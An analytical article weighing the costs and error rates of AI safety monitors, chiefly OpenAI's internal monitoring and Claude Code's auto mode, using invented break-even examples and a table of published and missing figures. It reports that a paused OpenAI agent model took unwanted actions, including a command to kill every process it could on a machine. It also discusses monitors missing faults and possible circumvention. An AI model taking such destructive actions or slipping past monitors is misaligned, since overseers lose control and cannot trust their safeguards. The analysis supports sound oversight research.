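OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* attributes this to wider coverage. OpenAI had begun monitoring all training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all use of a newer model, Astra, instead of only the riskiest runs.

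When monitoring costs a fixed percentage of a session's cost, longer sessions cost more to monitor. In the invented example, the running cost of $0.05 would be 20% of the cost of a $0.25 session. At that percentage, monitoring a $5 session would cost $1, and the company's break-even fault rate would rise from 0.12% to 0.33%.

OpenAI has far more to lose from a serious incident. Suppose its monitors catch half of these incidents, each catch saves $10 million, and monitoring costs $1 a session. Ignoring false alarms, monitoring is worthwhile if more than one session in five million leads to an incident. These amounts are invented, but they show how a developer could reasonably accept a 20% overhead with only a vague idea of the fault rate.

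At a rate that low, false alarms become the larger problem. If the system falsely alerted staff in one session in 10,000, they would respond to about 1,000 false alerts for each incident they caught. This is a good reason to run several automated investigations after the probes flag a session and before staff are alerted, even though each investigation may dismiss some real incidents.

### The return of a paused model

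Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI improved the model's training and added a monitor that can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. In July, OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI doesn't give the counts needed to calculate a TPR, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

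OpenAI's severity ratings may understate how dangerous some missed actions were. One missed action was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop on one machine. It did no damage only because it timed out. If a developer rates faults by their outcome, a monitor will look better whenever the agent's dangerous actions happen to fail.

OpenAI describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative. It has since tuned them to interrupt users less often, and says this did not weaken them. Starting with a sensitive monitor was sensible because the model had recently misbehaved and users could resume sessions paused by mistake. If the improved training then made faults rarer, a higher threshold for pausing sessions would be appropriate, but it would probably lower the TPR as well as the FPR unless the monitor itself improved. OpenAI would have to publish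 both rates from before and after the change to show that the safeguards were not weakened.

OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but this is hard to interpret without the number of sessions. Even 300 sessions without a serious circumvention would leave a 95% upper limit of 1% on the rate per session, assuming that the monitor or a user would have noticed any that occurred.

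### Published and missing inputs

The table lists the inputs to a deployment decision. Anthropic's are those it has published, and OpenAI's are those available from its July and August posts and from press accounts of its other monitoring reports.

| Input | Claude Code's auto mode | OpenAI's internal monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | Missing | Only a rough upper limit: under 1% of traffic for each common type of misbehaviour |
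| TPR | 83% on 52 real actions; 94% on synthetic data theft; 89% on planted commands | Missing; replays of a few known cases |
| FPR | 0.4% of harmless actions, before later changes | Missing |
| Cost of a false alarm | Usually one retry; no price given | Staff time or a paused run; no price given |
| Value of a true alarm | Missing | Missing |
| Running cost | A small number of extra tokens per action; no exact figure | Roughly 20% of the computing power monitored |
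| Comparator | No checks, or approval by people who caught 13.6% of planted commands | Earlier monitoring with narrower coverage; no error rates for it |

The 1% limit comes from *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news report on the monitoring OpenAI described in March 2026. The limit is too loose to settle a close decision, because it allows fault rates of both 1%, at which the company in the invented example should deploy its monitor, and 0.01%, at which it should not. The report also states that scheming and sabotage had not appeared in real use, but that finding applies only to sessions the monitors cover, and the Hugging Face incident began outside that coverage.

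OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges several of these problems. Counts from monitoring depend on what the agents are doing and on which failures the monitors can detect. A safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the agent would have done next. Tests can't easily solve these problems. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so those tests would have overestimated the fault rate in real use.

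OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside alignment training, isolated environments and safeguards that block actions, so the baseline for OpenAI's monitor is also an agent with those other protections. The monitor's benefit is only the harm it prevents that they would not have prevented.

A team that uses Claude Code can use its own records to estimate the most important missing number, the rate of dangerous actions. Suppose its agents take 100,000 actions in a month, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At Anthropic's published rates, the classifier would block about 480 actions, of which 83 would be dangerous. Staff could read the blocked actions to choose between auto mode and no checks. They could also read a random sample of the allowed actions to compare auto mode with careful human approval.

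Outsiders can't do this for OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI could give them much of what they need by publishing how many sessions it monitored, how many alerts staff confirmed and how many they dismissed, and how many faults it found in the random 5%.
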